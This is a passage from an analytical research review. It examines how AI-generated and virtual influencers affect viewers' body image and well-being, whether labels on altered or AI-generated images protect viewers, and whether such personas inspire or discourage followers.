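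The second was an experiment that randomly assigned 412 people to see a human or virtual influencer endorsing a beauty product, or to a control condition. Fear of missing out, the worry that other people are enjoying things without you, statistically accounted for the link between seeing influencers and lower well-being. The strength of the effect also depended on participants' regulatory focus, meaning whether they are more concerned with gaining things or avoiding losses. Dolan interprets the two studies together as showing that virtual influencers reduced well-being at least as much as human ones.

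Well-being is different from body image, since someone can envy an influencer's free skincare products and holidays without feeling worse about her own body. Fear of missing out fits that kind of envy better than envy of the influencer's looks. Barari's results are therefore some evidence that AI personas can make people feel worse about their lives, which is a different worry from the one Tian's team tested.

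How people feel about themselves is also hard to infer from what they write under a post. In *Real Talk, Virtual Faces*, Chaudhry, Benabderrahmane and Rahwan (2026) collected 69,498 YouTube comments on three virtual influencers and three human ones. They matched each virtual influencer with a human who made similar content and had a similar number of subscribers, pairing Lil Miquela, for example, with the fashion and lifestyle YouTuber Samantha Nicole. One AI model judged the tone of each comment and another assigned its topics.

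| Share of comments | Virtual influencers | Human influencers |
|---|---|---|
| Positive in tone | 66.9% | 76.6% |
| Negative in tone | 12.5% | 6.7% |
| About the influencer being artificial | 18.4% | 0.5% |
| Questioning authenticity | 6.2% | 3.7% |
| About appearance | 17.0% | 15.9% |
| Comparing oneself with others | 0.7% | 0.7% |

Comments on virtual influencers were almost twice as likely to be negative, and nearly one in five mentioned that the character was artificial. A viewer who calls a character creepy may still feel good about herself. Software that looks for unhappy language could easily count such comments as signs of lower well-being, which may explain part of the gap in Barari's first study.

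Negative comments on virtual influencers were also more concentrated in discussions of body image and mental health. This could mean that the characters upset people. It could equally mean that people were criticising the companies behind them for promoting impossible bodies, which would suggest they rejected the ideal.

Chaudhry and colleagues also looked for features of comments that tend to occur together. They measured this with "lift", which is how much more common one feature is among comments that have another feature than among comments in general. In their made-up example, four of five comments are positive, including all three that mention looks and sound agreeable, so the lift is 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25. In the real data, appearance was part of several such patterns for virtual influencers and none for human ones, even though people mentioned it about equally often for both. So people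 seem to talk about a virtual influencer's looks in more predictable ways, but this finding doesn't show whether they feel worse afterwards.

Comments in which people compared themselves with others made up the same tiny share for virtual and human influencers, roughly 200 and 280 comments respectively. This doesn't show that people compare themselves equally with both, because most people who feel plain after watching a fashion video don't say so in public. Chaudhry and colleagues do not claim that being virtual caused any of the differences, since the influencers and their audiences may have differed in other ways.

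Two weaker studies disagree. *How do social media influencers affect followers' psychological and behavioral responses?* (Fernandes, Mostafa and Silva, 2025) analysed 303 survey responses and found that human influencers had stronger negative effects on followers' emotional and mental well-being than virtual ones. The survey also covered comparison, fear of missing out, social withdrawal and "phubbing", which means ignoring the people around you to look at your phone. But people choose whom to follow. Someone who spends hours a day on Instagram probably follows many human influencers and perhaps one virtual one, so the study may attribute harm to human influencers that comes from the time spent on Instagram.

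*Human vs. Virtual Influencers* (Lai, 2023), a master's thesis with 156 participants, compared human and virtual influencers who looked "unnaturally" sexy. The virtual ones aroused more benign envy, which makes people want what someone else has without resenting them for it, and led to more buying for pleasure. This suggests that people can envy artificial people, but it doesn't show that participants felt worse about themselves.

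Two studies suggest that virtual influencers do less harm than human ones, one suggests that they do more, and the most careful one, Tian's, found no clear difference. All four have trouble separating the effect of being artificial from other influences, so I would put most weight on Tian's and expect the two kinds of influencer to do roughly similar harm when they look equally good.

In practice, AI-generated people and real ones may not look equally good. Tian's team matched the AI influencers with human ones, but the generators tested by Alvero and colleagues produced faces that people found more attractive than those in ordinary photographs. If brands replace ordinary-looking people with AI-generated ones, the change in looks could do more harm than the fact that the new people are artificial.

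### Which features of a persona matter?

Two of the experiments compared versions of a virtual influencer. In Popa's, the more human-like version did more harm than the less human-like one. Appearance comparison statistically explained part of the effect, which suggests that people compare themselves with characters who aren't human.

But the less human-like character may also have been less beautiful, and no participants saw a human influencer or a neutral picture. The less human-like character may have had no effect, or both characters may have done harm, one more than the other.

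The human-like influencer also made women more inclined to buy, and comparison again accounted for part of the effect. If this holds up, a company could profit from using the character that makes its customers feel worse. One thesis can't establish that, but the possibility is a reason not to rely on brands to notice and fix the harm.

Lin and Bi (2026), in *Designed to Inspire or to Compare?*, varied virtual influencers' body shape and signs of wealth in made-up posts shown to 174 American women. The two features jointly influenced how far the women internalised the appearance ideal, so the effect of a thin body may depend on how wealthy the influencer seems. This is plausible, because pairing a certain look with a luxurious life can make the look seem like the way to get that life.

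The posts more clearly affected how much women compared their own looks with the influencer's once Lin and Bi accounted for social appearance anxiety, the fear that other people will judge one's looks. People with this fear may be more sensitive to what a post shows. That fits Bennett's suggestion that viewers worry about what others will expect of them, although Lin and Bi did not test her idea.

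If Lin and Bi used two body shapes and two levels of wealth, there were only about 44 women for each combination. Small experiments are especially likely to miss whether one feature changes the effect of another, and the effects they do detect are often overestimates. Every participant saw a virtual influencer, so the study can help to show which posts do more harm, but not whether virtual influencers in general do any.

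Lin and Bi also found that women's appreciation of their own bodies helped explain the link between their thoughts about the posts and how much they engaged with them. This gives marketers who want engagement some reason to care about body image. Whether they protect it depends on whether people engage more when they feel good or bad.

### The older studies used older characters

The experiments by Deng and Jiang, Barari, Popa and Lai date from 2023 or earlier, when artists made most virtual influencers with 3D software. Popa cites a 2022 survey in which only 38.6% of participants knew that virtual influencers existed. By contrast, most of the popular female characters in Merlo's 2026 sample could pass for real people in photographs.

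It isn't clear whether newer characters do more harm, but Popa's result suggests that they do, because they look more human. The "uncanny valley" also suggests this. It is the idea that people like an artificial figure more as it becomes more lifelike, until it is almost human and seems eerie. Popa describes a dip in liking at about 80% to 85% of human likeness and a second peak beyond it. Viewers are unlikely to envy a character they find eerie, so if some older characters fell into this dip, studies of them may have underestimated the harm that today's characters do.

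On the other hand, people have become used to artificial influencers, and someone who sees dozens a week may look at each one less closely than someone who saw their first in 2022. *Filtering Trust* and Tian's experiment both date from 2026 and used AI-generated pictures, so they are a better guide to current reactions than the older studies. Image generators keep changing, though, and neither experiment can show how people will react to future pictures.

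### Who is missing?

The most obvious gap is in research on men. *Filtering Trust* and the studies by Tian, Popa, Kaplan, and Lin and Bi all recruited only women. Men also see AI-generated people, many of them muscular. Axios found AI-generated fitness influencers and body transformations among the dozens of posts it reviewed. A man who goes to the gym might think a fake transformation shows what twelve weeks of training can do, and conclude that he is doing something wrong.

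None of the experiments on body image included anyone under 18, as far as their descriptions show. Popa's youngest participants were 26. This is a serious omission, because the best evidence that retouched photos in particular do harm comes from girls of 14 to 18. *Impact of artificial intelligence-generated self-images on children's body image development* reports a survey of children in Mexico, but it is about AI pictures of the children themselves, which may affect them quite differently from pictures of strangers.

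People with eating disorders may also react more strongly than the general public. Bennett told Axios that clinicians are seeing patients who struggle with AI and with the pressures of social media more generally. This is an impression from practice, so it can't show how much of the problem is due to AI. But experiments that recruit students and online panels will include few such patients, and their average results could miss severe harm to a few people.

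The participants were also mostly from the United States or Britain. Tian's sample was about 67% white and 28% Black, and Popa's was entirely white. Image generators idealise some ethnic groups more than others, so women from the less idealised groups may feel further from the ideal. Testing this would take large groups of women of each ethnicity.

Nobody seems to have studied how AI personas affect people's self-image over time. In all the experiments on body image, participants saw a set of pictures and answered questions in one sitting. Followers see the same character for months and may grow fond of her. Gerber and colleagues found that comparisons have stronger effects when the other person is close, so the same picture might hurt a follower more than a stranger. But followers who feel bad might also unfollow, leaving mostly people who enjoy the character. The 31 followers interviewed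 for *Self-comparing with virtual influencers* (Nasr, Mousavi and Michaelidou, 2024) described both envy and inspiration, but interviews can't show which effect is stronger over time.

A Dutch experiment shows how researchers could study the effects of AI personas on self-image. According to MediaCat's *Study: Women bond with AI and human creators in the same way*, 185 young women interacted with a creator's post or story every day for a month. Everyone saw the same profiles, but for one group the researchers altered the creator's photos with a "Beauty Cartoon" filter and added hashtags identifying her as an AI influencer. The women bonded with both versions in the same way. The researchers studied the bond rather than self-image, but they could easily have added a few weekly questions about body satisfaction.

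However, they would have needed many more women. The average correlation between social media use and later body image is about −0.08. If following an AI persona has an effect of similar size, a study needs roughly 1,200 people for an 80% chance of detecting it.

Researchers have also concentrated on personas that look perfect. Nobody knows whether an AI-generated woman with an ordinary body would reassure viewers as photographs of larger women seemed to in Bould's experiments. Some fashion brands already use AI-generated plus-size models, and Southern Methodist University's *AI models in body-positivity ads feels hypocritical; disclosures can help* describes research there that found people thought less of the brands for it. That research was about opinions of the brand, so it would be worth asking the same people how they feel about their own bodies.

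## Do labels that say an image is altered or artificial protect viewers?

Labels on retouched photographs have mostly failed to protect women's body image, and some wordings may make vulnerable women feel worse. Labels on AI-generated pictures make people less likely to believe what the pictures seem to show, but a viewer can disbelieve a picture and still like her own body less after seeing it.

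The argument for labels is that a woman who sees a notice that a photograph is retouched will realise that the model doesn't really look like that, stop comparing herself with the model, and so feel no worse about her own body. Researchers can test each of these steps separately.

Women notice the labels. *Reality check* (Bury, Tiggemann and Slater, 2013) tracked the eye movements of 60 women looking at fashion advertisements. Those who saw labelled versions spent significantly more time looking at the area where the label was. Labels seem to fail at later steps, after women have noticed them.

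### Tests on retouched photographs

Danthinne, Giorgianni and Rodgers (2020), in *Labels to prevent the detrimental effects of media on body image*, reviewed the research on labels because earlier findings conflicted. McComb and Mills (2020), in *A systematic review on the effects of media disclaimers*, reviewed 15 experiments on young women and concluded that labels were ineffective overall. (This is Sarah McComb, not the McComb who led the meta-analysis of upward comparison on social media.) According to York University's *Disclaimers on retouched photos don’t solve problem of negative body image* (2019), labels made no difference to body dissatisfaction in 11 of the experiments, reduced it in three and increased it in one.

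Counting significant results is a crude method, because small experiments often miss small benefits. If labels had no effect, about one of the 15 experiments should have produced a significant result by chance, but four did. Labels may help in some circumstances and hurt in others, or journals may have preferred the more striking results.

Tiggemann and Brown (2018), in *Labelling fashion magazine advertisements*, compared four kinds of label. They showed 15 fashion advertisements with thin, attractive models to 340 female students, randomly assigned to five groups of about 68. One group saw no labels, and another saw a generic notice that the image had been digitally altered. A third saw a "consequence" label warning that looking at such images might make women feel bad about themselves. The fourth saw an "informational" label describing the model as underweight, and the fifth saw a graphic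 label, a picture of a paintbrush.

The women were more dissatisfied with their bodies after seeing the advertisements, and no label significantly reduced this. The consequence and informational labels also led the women to see the models as more realistic and to compare their own looks with the models' more.

Neither of those two labels mentions retouching, which may be why they backfired. A notice that a model is underweight implies that she is a real person who is that thin. A warning that pictures make women feel bad may prompt a reader to ask herself whether they make her feel bad. The generic notice did mention alteration, and it neither increased comparison nor helped.

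The experiment had no neutral control group, so it can't show how much of the rise in dissatisfaction came from the models. *Warning* (Tiggemann, Brown and colleagues, 2017) included one. Of its 320 students, 64 looked at magazine spreads of products such as shoes and perfume. The others looked at fashion spreads with thin models, which had either no label or a small, large or very large one reading "Warning: These images have been digitally altered". The largest label took up 7% of the page, the minimum size required by an Israeli law on retouched advertising.

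Women who saw the models were more dissatisfied with their bodies afterwards than those who saw products (p = .03). Women who saw the models with labels did no better than those who saw them without labels (p = .92), and larger labels worked no better than small ones. The labels also did not make the models seem less realistic or reduce comparison.

The team had hoped to replicate a 2012 experiment by Slater and colleagues, which found that labels on fashion spreads reduced body dissatisfaction. They suggest that the earlier result may have been a fluke, or that women have since learned more about airbrushing, so a label would add less.

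Labels may affect some women more than the averages suggest. McComb and Mills found that warning labels increased dissatisfaction among women who already disliked their bodies or had internalised the thin ideal. Labels that named the altered body parts did the same among women who often compared themselves with others. Women who already restricted their eating ate less after seeing a model with a warning label than after seeing her without one.

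The evidence on these groups is inconsistent, however. In the 2017 experiment, women who had internalised the thin ideal felt worse than other women when there was no label or a small one, but not when the label was large. Testing several labels against several personality traits will produce some patterns by chance, so I trust these results less than the overall finding.

Older women don't seem to benefit either. In *Evidence-based policy solutions to prevent eating disorders*, Blomquist, Pate and colleagues (2022) recruited 872 adult women online and showed them 20 fashion advertisements with one of four labels or none. Body dissatisfaction rose in every group. Women who saw labels and remembered them were less satisfied with their bodies than women who saw no labels. This doesn't show that the labels did harm, because women who worry about their bodies may be more likely to remember a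 notice about weight or health.

### Why don't the labels work?

Labels may come too late to protect viewers. Gilbert and colleagues argued that people compare themselves with others automatically and only correct for it afterwards. If so, a woman may already feel worse by the time she reads the label. *Disclaimer labels on fashion magazine advertisements* (Bury, Tiggemann and Slater, 2016) tested this by warning women in advance.

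In one experiment, 280 female students received a folder of 15 advertisements, 11 of which showed thin models. Half of the women first read a message on the cover explaining that nearly all such images are airbrushed or digitally altered, while the rest read a message about types of magazine. Half of each group then saw labelled advertisements, and the other half saw the originals. The women rated their dissatisfaction with their weight and appearance from 0 to 100 before and after.

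| What the women saw | Before | After | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning, no labels | 46.4 | 47.9 | 1.5 |
| Labels only | 52.1 | 55.7 | 3.6 |
| Warning only | 43.6 | 44.5 | 0.8 |
| Warning and labels | 47.0 | 48.9 | 1.9 |

Neither the warning nor the labels made a significant difference. Dissatisfaction rose by an average of 1.4 points among women who had read the warning and 2.6 points among those who hadn't, so an early warning may help a little. It rose by 2.7 points among women who saw labels and 1.2 points among those who didn't.

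The published figures give a 95% confidence interval for the labels' effect that runs from a benefit of about 1.5 points to a harm of about 4.6 points. A large benefit is unlikely, but the whole rise was only about 2 points, so the study could have missed an effect large enough to remove most of it.

The figures also imply that women's ratings before and after correlated at about 0.88. If the ratings in *Filtering Trust* correlated as strongly, that study needed about 157 women per group for a good chance of detecting a label that halved the usual drop. It had about 148, so its failure to find a benefit is slightly stronger evidence against one than it first appeared.

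Another explanation is that labels draw attention to the model's body. In the 2013 eye-tracking study, women who read a label naming particular body parts tended to look at those parts next, although the groups did not differ overall in how long they looked at any part of the body. In a later study by the same researchers, however, described by MacCallum and Widdows (2016) in *Altered Images*, women looked more often and for longer at areas such as the waist when the advertisement had a label, especially one that named the area. Among women who saw those specific labels, the extra attention predicted a bigger rise in body dissatisfaction. This doesn't prove that looking caused the rise, because a woman who dislikes her waist might both look at the model's waist for longer and feel worse.

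A plain "AI-generated" notice doesn't mention a body part, so it should avoid some of this problem, but it could still make people look longer at the body as they search for mistakes.

The explanation I find most convincing is that a label doesn't change the ideal that the image presents. In the 2016 experiment, women rated the models' realism at about 2.5 out of 7 whether or not they had seen a label or a warning. They already knew that the models didn't look like that in person. Women who found the models more realistic compared themselves with them somewhat more (a correlation of .23), but they were no more dissatisfied with their bodies afterwards (.03).

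MacCallum and Widdows suggest that beauty works partly as a moral ideal. People feel they *should* go to the gym and have let themselves go if they don't, and they can feel this even when they know the ideal body is impossible. Good looks also bring real rewards. MacCallum and Widdows cite an estimate that good-looking workers earn 3% or 4% more. Labelling a model as fake doesn't change what employers or partners prefer.

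Mauer (2026) came to a similar conclusion about Instagram in the doctoral dissertation *Beyond the Label*. In focus groups, young Romanians and Germans said they knew that influencers retouch their pictures and could spot the signs, but still compared themselves with them. In an online experiment in Germany, labels on retouched pictures did not protect people's body image.

People in the focus groups also tended to think that social media affected others more than themselves. This fits Brooke Bennett's suggestion that viewers worry about what less sceptical people will expect of them. If she is right, a label that everyone can see might help more than a private warning, because viewers would know that their classmates had seen it too. Researchers would need to test this with people who know each other, since someone taking part alone doesn't know what her friends have been told.

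### What AI labels do change

The best evidence on AI labels is about misinformation. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 7,579 Americans in total. Each person saw a social media post with an AI-generated picture that fact-checkers or journalists had found misleading. Some of the posts had labels. After a distracting task, participants rated how much they believed the post's main claim.

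Labels reduced belief by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. If 100 people who had not seen a label were ranked from least to most belief, the average person who had seen one would place about 41st.

The wording mattered. In the first experiment, an "AI-generated" label reduced belief by 0.14 standard deviations and a "manipulated" label by 0.27. In the second, the largest reduction (0.34) came from a label that described the picture as AI-generated and warned that it could mislead people. A warning about harm might not work for body image, though, because the nearest equivalent in Tiggemann and Brown's experiment, the consequence label, made women compare themselves more.

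Even when an "AI-generated" label reduced belief in a post, it hardly changed how willing people were to like or share it. Someone may enjoy a picture without believing it, and a follower could similarly know that a character is computer-generated and still admire her figure.

Labelling an image as fake can give a viewer reason to drop a false belief without giving her reason to feel differently about herself. Suppose she believes a politician was arrested only because she saw a fake photograph of the arrest. Once she learns the photograph is fake, she has no reason to believe it happened. If she sees an AI-generated woman in a swimsuit, a label may convince her that the woman doesn't exist. But her wish for a smaller waist never depended on the woman existing, so the label gives her no reason to drop it.

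Fake videos can influence viewers even after a warning. *Seeing is Believing* describes three experiments in which people watched a deepfake, a realistic fake video, of someone apparently confessing to a crime or a moral offence, and some were warned beforehand that it was fake. According to the published version, *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026), the video still influenced people who said they believed the warning, although the way the researchers framed the task may explain some of this. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a study in two countries in which viewers found fake videos of politicians much less believable than genuine ones, yet still thought less of the politicians. This is closer to what happens with body image, where an image can leave an impression even on viewers who do not believe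 it.

Labels can also mislead. The Debrief covered an experiment with more than 400 people in which an AI label made false science posts seem more credible and accurate ones less credible. Wittenberg and colleagues tested only misleading pictures, so their results can't show whether labels make people better at judging pictures or just more suspicious of them.

In *From AI labels to trust*, Fu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) showed 617 people an AI-generated video of more than five minutes about a time-management method. Some saw a version with the label "AI-Generated Content/Synthetic Video" in the top left corner throughout, taking up about 5% of the frame. The label made the video seem less authentic but had no direct effect on how much people trusted it or wanted to share it. That is reasonable, since advice about time management can be sound whoever made it. The researchers excluded eight people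 who failed to identify which version they had seen, so the study may slightly overstate how well a label works on people who barely look at it.

*Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) found that users saw more detailed labels on AI-generated images as more transparent but didn't engage with the images any more or less. None of these experiments on wording and placement measured how viewers felt about themselves, so they can't show which AI label would best protect viewers' self-image.

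### Can a label make things worse?

MacCallum and Widdows describe several experiments in which labels seemed to backfire. In one, Bissell told women about digital retouching, then showed them pictures of swimsuit models with a line saying the picture had been enhanced. These women found the models more attractive and had a stronger desire to look like them than women who saw the same pictures without any explanation.

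In another experiment, teenagers saw photographs of ordinary young adults of their own sex. Some saw the originals, some saw subtly retouched versions, and some saw the retouched versions with a label. Only those who saw the label had lower physical self-esteem afterwards. Perhaps being told that blemishes had been removed reminded them of their own. This result does not fit easily with the study by Kleemans and colleagues, in which edited photos harmed girls who had not been told about the editing.

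Selimbegović and Chatard found that seeing a single labelled picture made negative thoughts come to mind more easily, and that this happened again when people saw the picture without the label two weeks and two months later. Such a lasting effect from one picture would be remarkable, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

In the research poster *How Disclosure of Synthetic Humans in Advertising Shapes Women's Self-Esteem*, Crolic proposes that telling women a model is AI-generated makes them feel more objectified, meaning treated as a body instead of a person, and that this lowers their self-esteem. The poster doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that a woman who learns that a company has replaced its models with generated bodies might conclude that it valued the models only for their bodies.

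Crolic designed three studies to test this:

- In the first, 597 people saw a clothing advertisement with artificial models, with or without a notice that they "are not real people", and rated objectification. Gender was a second factor in the design.
- In the second, 290 women saw a similar advertisement and rated both objectification and self-esteem.
- In the third, 384 women saw a perfume advertisement that showed either a body or a face, to test whether the effect of disclosure depends on what the picture shows.

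The poster gives no results, so the idea is still a hypothesis. The second study is large enough that it would probably detect a drop in self-esteem of about a third of a standard deviation, but it could easily miss a smaller one. All the advertisements used artificial models, so the studies can show whether disclosure hurts, but not whether women would feel better if the company hired real models.

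### Captions and "unretouched" notices

On social media, people can add disclaimers to their own pictures. An influencer might write that she took 50 photos to get this one and was holding her stomach in. One might expect this to work better than an official notice, since it comes from the person viewers are comparing themselves with.

These labels don't seem to protect viewers. Livingston, Holland and Fardouly (2020), in *Exposing digital posing*, found that such captions did not make the pictures seem less realistic, reduce comparison or protect women's mood and body image. Viewers also judged the woman who posted the pictures to be less warm when she used the captions. Fardouly and Holland, in *Social media is not real life*, tested disclaimer comments on idealised pictures with 164 American women aged 18 to 25, and the pictures harmed their body image with or without the comments.

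The makers of a virtual influencer could write a franker caption than any human influencer could, because they could say that the character has no real body. Popa's disclaimer contained much the same information, and it didn't reduce the harm in that experiment either.

Some brands instead label their pictures as unretouched. In an experiment with young women, such a label made no difference to body dissatisfaction. But the pictures came from fashion magazines and advertisements and had probably been retouched, so the experiment tested the label rather than the effect of unretouched pictures. Earlier research on Aerie's unretouched advertisements was slightly more encouraging.

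If AI-generated people become common, brands may want to certify that their models are human. This could help viewers by bringing back some ordinary-looking bodies. It could also harm them when the model is very beautiful, because they can no longer tell themselves that nobody really looks like that.

### What labels are still good for

Labels are useful when the harm comes from a false belief. A label could stop a man from taking an AI-generated body transformation as proof of what training can do, even if he still wants the body. Shoppers also have a practical reason to know when no real person has worn the jacket in a picture, since the picture is then poor evidence of how it fits.

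People also want to be told when an image is altered or artificial. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2026), a study of AI labels as a safeguard against misinformation, focus group members thought labels would be helpful but were wary of how they would work in practice. Mauer's participants wanted influencers to be more open about editing. Mauer argues that openness supports credibility, which was the only influencer quality in that experiment that made people more inclined to buy.

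It is less clear whether disclosure hurts companies. *How well will this brand work* (2018) found that people liked a brand more when it disclosed that its advertisement was retouched, apparently because admitting a drawback made the advertisement more persuasive. In *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures* (2026), an experiment with 817 American adults, participants rated AI-generated headshots as higher in quality than professional photographs of the same people, but rated pictures lower when told they were AI-generated. If disclosure can make a brand more appealing, a company might willingly label its pictures and keep using the same idealised bodies.

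Labels might help most if software can read them. Platforms could then let users hide pictures of artificial people, and researchers could count how many of these pictures a teenager sees in a week. Hiding the pictures would prevent viewers from comparing themselves with the people shown, which no label wording has yet done.

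## Do AI personas inspire people or discourage them?

Some followers of virtual influencers say the characters inspire them, others say the characters make them feel bad about themselves, and at least one has said both. A possible explanation comes from research on human role models, which found that a more successful person tends to motivate people who think they could do something similar and discourage people who think they couldn't. This finding is hard to apply to AI personas, because no one has actually done what they appear to have done.

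Comparisons that make people feel worse can still motivate them. According to *The role of comparison processes in maintenance goals*, comparing themselves with someone better off encourages people to make progress if they think they could get there too, but it also lowers their opinion of where they are now. A woman who runs with a slightly faster friend might be less pleased with her own times and train harder because of it. The experiments on AI-generated women measured how participants felt just after seeing the pictures, so they can't show whether anyone later took up exercise, gave it up, or carried on as before.

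### When a star motivates people

In 1997, Penelope Lockwood and Ziva Kunda ran the classic experiments on whether role models inspire or discourage people. Lockwood's doctoral thesis, *How Do People Respond to Role Models* (1998), describes how a highly successful teacher inspired future teachers, while a successful accountant had no effect on them. People apparently respond only to stars who are relevant to them.

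Participants who thought they could match a relevant star's success saw themselves more positively after learning about the star, while those who thought they couldn't saw themselves more negatively. Some of the discouraged participants were too far into their careers to match what the star had done by the same stage. For example, a first-year student who reads about a prize-winning final-year student has time to catch up, but a student about to graduate does not. Other discouraged participants believed that their abilities were fixed.

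Gartzia et al. (2021) also found that role models raised people's estimates of their own chances of success, along with their motivation and goals, only when people thought they could match the role model. Both teams studied human role models.

In the thesis, Lockwood asked whether a star in an unrelated field could affect people. Lockwood proposed that people can draw an analogy between their own life and that of someone quite unlike them. A white feminist, for example, might do so with Martin Luther King because both were fighting discrimination. To test this, Lockwood had students read about successful people in other fields, some of whom had overcome an obstacle. The students then rated themselves and predicted their grades and class standing.

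In one experiment, students with low self-esteem reacted more strongly to a successful person who had overcome poor university grades than to one who hadn't, while students with high self-esteem reacted to both. In the other, white students reacted more strongly to a Black role model who had overcome discrimination than to a white one who had not faced it, although the white one was superficially more like them. In both experiments, a relevant role model improved the self-ratings of students with high self-esteem and lowered those of students with low self-esteem.

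Writers can easily invent an obstacle for a virtual influencer, such as bad grades or rejection by a record label. If Lockwood's results apply to artificial characters, such a story would make the character relevant to more people. The story would also matter most to people with low self-esteem and tend to make them feel worse.

Other studies, however, found that people with low self-esteem can benefit from upward comparison. Lockwood describes a study in which people with low self-esteem rated themselves as more attractive after seeing a better-looking person who shared their birthday. In another, a clearly superior fellow student inspired students with low self-esteem and deflated those with high self-esteem. Lockwood suggests that the confident students saw a rival, while the others saw someone too distant to compete with.

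One-sided bonds may help people with low self-esteem too. Derrick, Gabriel and Tippin (2008), in *Parasocial relationships and self-discrepancies*, found that students with low self-esteem felt closest to celebrities who resembled the person they ideally wanted to be. Thinking about their favourite celebrity moved them closer to that ideal. The study looked at human celebrities, but if fondness for a virtual influencer works the same way, an insecure follower might benefit from a character that makes insecure people with no attachment to it feel worse.

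### Benign and malicious envy

In *Leveling up and down*, the Dutch psychologists van de Ven, Zeelenberg and Pieters distinguish benign envy, which makes people want to rise to the level of the person they envy, from malicious envy, which makes them want to bring that person down. Dutch has separate words for the two, so the researchers could ask Dutch participants to recall an occasion of each and compare the experiences.

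In *Appraisal patterns of envy and related emotions*, the same researchers then tested what determines which kind of envy people feel. They varied how much the other person seemed to deserve the advantage and how much control participants had over their own situation. Neither factor changed how strong the envy was, but both affected its type. The less deserved the advantage seemed, the more malicious envy people felt.

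How much better off the other person is also matters. *Emotional Dynamics of Social Comparisons* (Diel, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) draws on reports of 2,976 comparisons from daily life. Benign envy was strongest when the other person was moderately better off, whereas malicious envy rose especially when the gap was extreme. People who felt benign envy tended to plan more effort, while those who felt malicious envy tended to disengage from the goal. These are associations, so part of the pattern may arise because motivated people take others' success better.

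On this evidence, a flawless AI persona should be bad at motivating people, because the gap is extreme and the character has done nothing to deserve its advantages. But malicious envy involves wanting to bring someone down, and a computer-generated character has no reputation or happiness to lose. Viewers might instead resent the company that runs it, or their resentment might fade once they remember that nobody has the life they were envying.

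### What can "attainable" mean for someone who never earned anything?

When a human star succeeds, people learn that at least one person has done it, and the star's life story gives them some idea how. An AI persona offers neither kind of evidence. Miquela's songs and Prada campaign are real, but a company's team produced them, so her career is a poor guide to what a 22-year-old singer could achieve by herself.

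Whether an AI persona inspires or discourages people depends on whether they compare themselves with its body, home or conduct. Its body may be anatomically impossible, and even a possible one doesn't show what diet or training would produce it. Some real people live in homes like the ones pictured, so those are attainable in principle, but an image generator can draw a penthouse as easily as a small flat. If the persona's conduct includes promoting a beach clean-up, a follower can join one even if the persona never has.

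People in Lockwood and Kunda's experiments were motivated by the belief that they could match the star, whether or not they really could. An AI persona can therefore inspire people by misleading them. A man who believes that an AI-generated body came from training might join a gym and get fitter, then decide he has failed because he doesn't look like the picture.

Learning that the picture is artificial removes that false hope. He might then decide that the picture has nothing to do with him, as the future teachers apparently did with the accountant, and feel little. Or he might still see the body as a standard, now knowing he can't reach it, and that situation discouraged people in Lockwood and Kunda's experiments. Labels have worked poorly, which suggests that at least some viewers keep the standard.

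### What followers describe

Nasr and colleagues interviewed 31 people who followed virtual influencers on Instagram. When they compared themselves upward, some felt envy or jealousy, which are contrast reactions. Others felt inspiration, optimism or admiration, which fits assimilation.

Followers also compared themselves downward with the characters, and then felt worry or sympathy. They could do this because writers give virtual influencers troubles as well as successes. A follower who reads about a character's scripted break-up might start to worry about her own relationship.

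Some people also felt ashamed because the influencer was not human. Someone who envies an AI-generated waist may then feel foolish for envying it, which adds to the original harm. Questionnaires may also underestimate how much people compare themselves with AI personas, because those who are embarrassed about it are less likely to admit it.

Followers coped by managing their emotions and by changing their behaviour. That might mean reminding themselves that the character is made up, or muting the account.

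*Virtual Influencers versus Real Connections* quotes many followers, so it gives a fuller picture of what they say. The researchers sent direct messages to followers of virtual influencers' official accounts and interviewed 40 of those who replied, aged 18 to 56, for about an hour each on Zoom. One 21-year-old woman envied the virtual influencer Miquela's clothes, lifestyle and thinness, "even if she is a robot".

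A 29-year-old follower who was an influencer herself had a more practical complaint. Miquela had far more followers than she did, which left her "questioning why people follow her and not me". She also wanted to know why the person behind the account stayed hidden. She saw the character as a competitor for the same audience, with real people behind it whom she could resent.

Other followers found the characters encouraging. A 23-year-old called one her role model and expected to be less successful than the character, but thought "I can do something better than who I am today". That is a sensible way to use an unattainable standard, because she used the character to choose what to work towards but decided for herself how far to go.

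In the published quotations, people mostly envied the characters' possessions and looks, such as clothes, coffees, expensive brands and thin bodies. Those who felt motivated more often wanted to do something, like work on themselves or support a cause, although one woman hoped to become rich enough to travel with her friends. Researchers choose which quotations to publish, so this pattern may not hold for all 40 people, but it fits the idea that a persona's conduct is easier to match than its looks.

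One 23-year-old woman was jealous of the characters' expensive brands, felt very bad about herself when she saw their perfect pictures, and was thankful for Miquela's attention to environmental causes. Averaging over followers like her could produce a score near zero, even though the characters affected her in several ways.

Interviews like these are good evidence that people can envy a character they know to be artificial, but they don't show how often this happens. Both teams interviewed people who were still following, so they would have missed anyone who got discouraged and left. The claim that teenagers wish to be like Miquela came from a 55-year-old, and nobody under 18 took part in the 40 interviews. The interviews also can't show whether the followers who felt motivated acted on it.

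Researchers could study whether AI personas inspire or discourage people by surveying them repeatedly during ordinary days. In *Prepare to Compare*, Diel, Hofmann and colleagues told 349 people to focus on comparing upward at some times and downward at others, and collected reports of 8,137 comparisons over six days. A similar study could question followers after a virtual influencer's post, then ask them that evening whether they had practised, exercised, shopped or given up on something.

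### Buying, dieting and cosmetic surgery

Studies of virtual influencers have most directly examined the aspiration to buy things. This is also the easiest aspiration to satisfy, because a follower can buy the jacket a persona wears but can't get its generated body.

Comparison could lead to a purchase in at least two ways, through consolation or through imitation. Popa drew on earlier research suggesting that women who feel bad about their bodies after seeing unrealistic models buy things to relieve the feeling, and expected very human-like virtual influencers to have the same effect. Imitation could follow from benign envy. If this envy makes people want to match those they envy, shopping is a quick way to feel that they are doing so, which would fit Lai's finding that virtual influencers prompted both benign envy and buying for pleasure.

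A company profits in either case, so it can't tell from its sales figures whether customers are happy or miserable. Displayed wealth may matter too, as Lin and Bi's experiment suggests, and so may the fear of missing out that Barari linked to lower well-being.

*Virtual Influencers versus Real Connections* cites a survey in which 58% of consumers followed a virtual influencer and 35% had bought a brand that one promoted. The 35% figure doesn't show that the influencers caused the purchases, since some people may already have been buying the brand.

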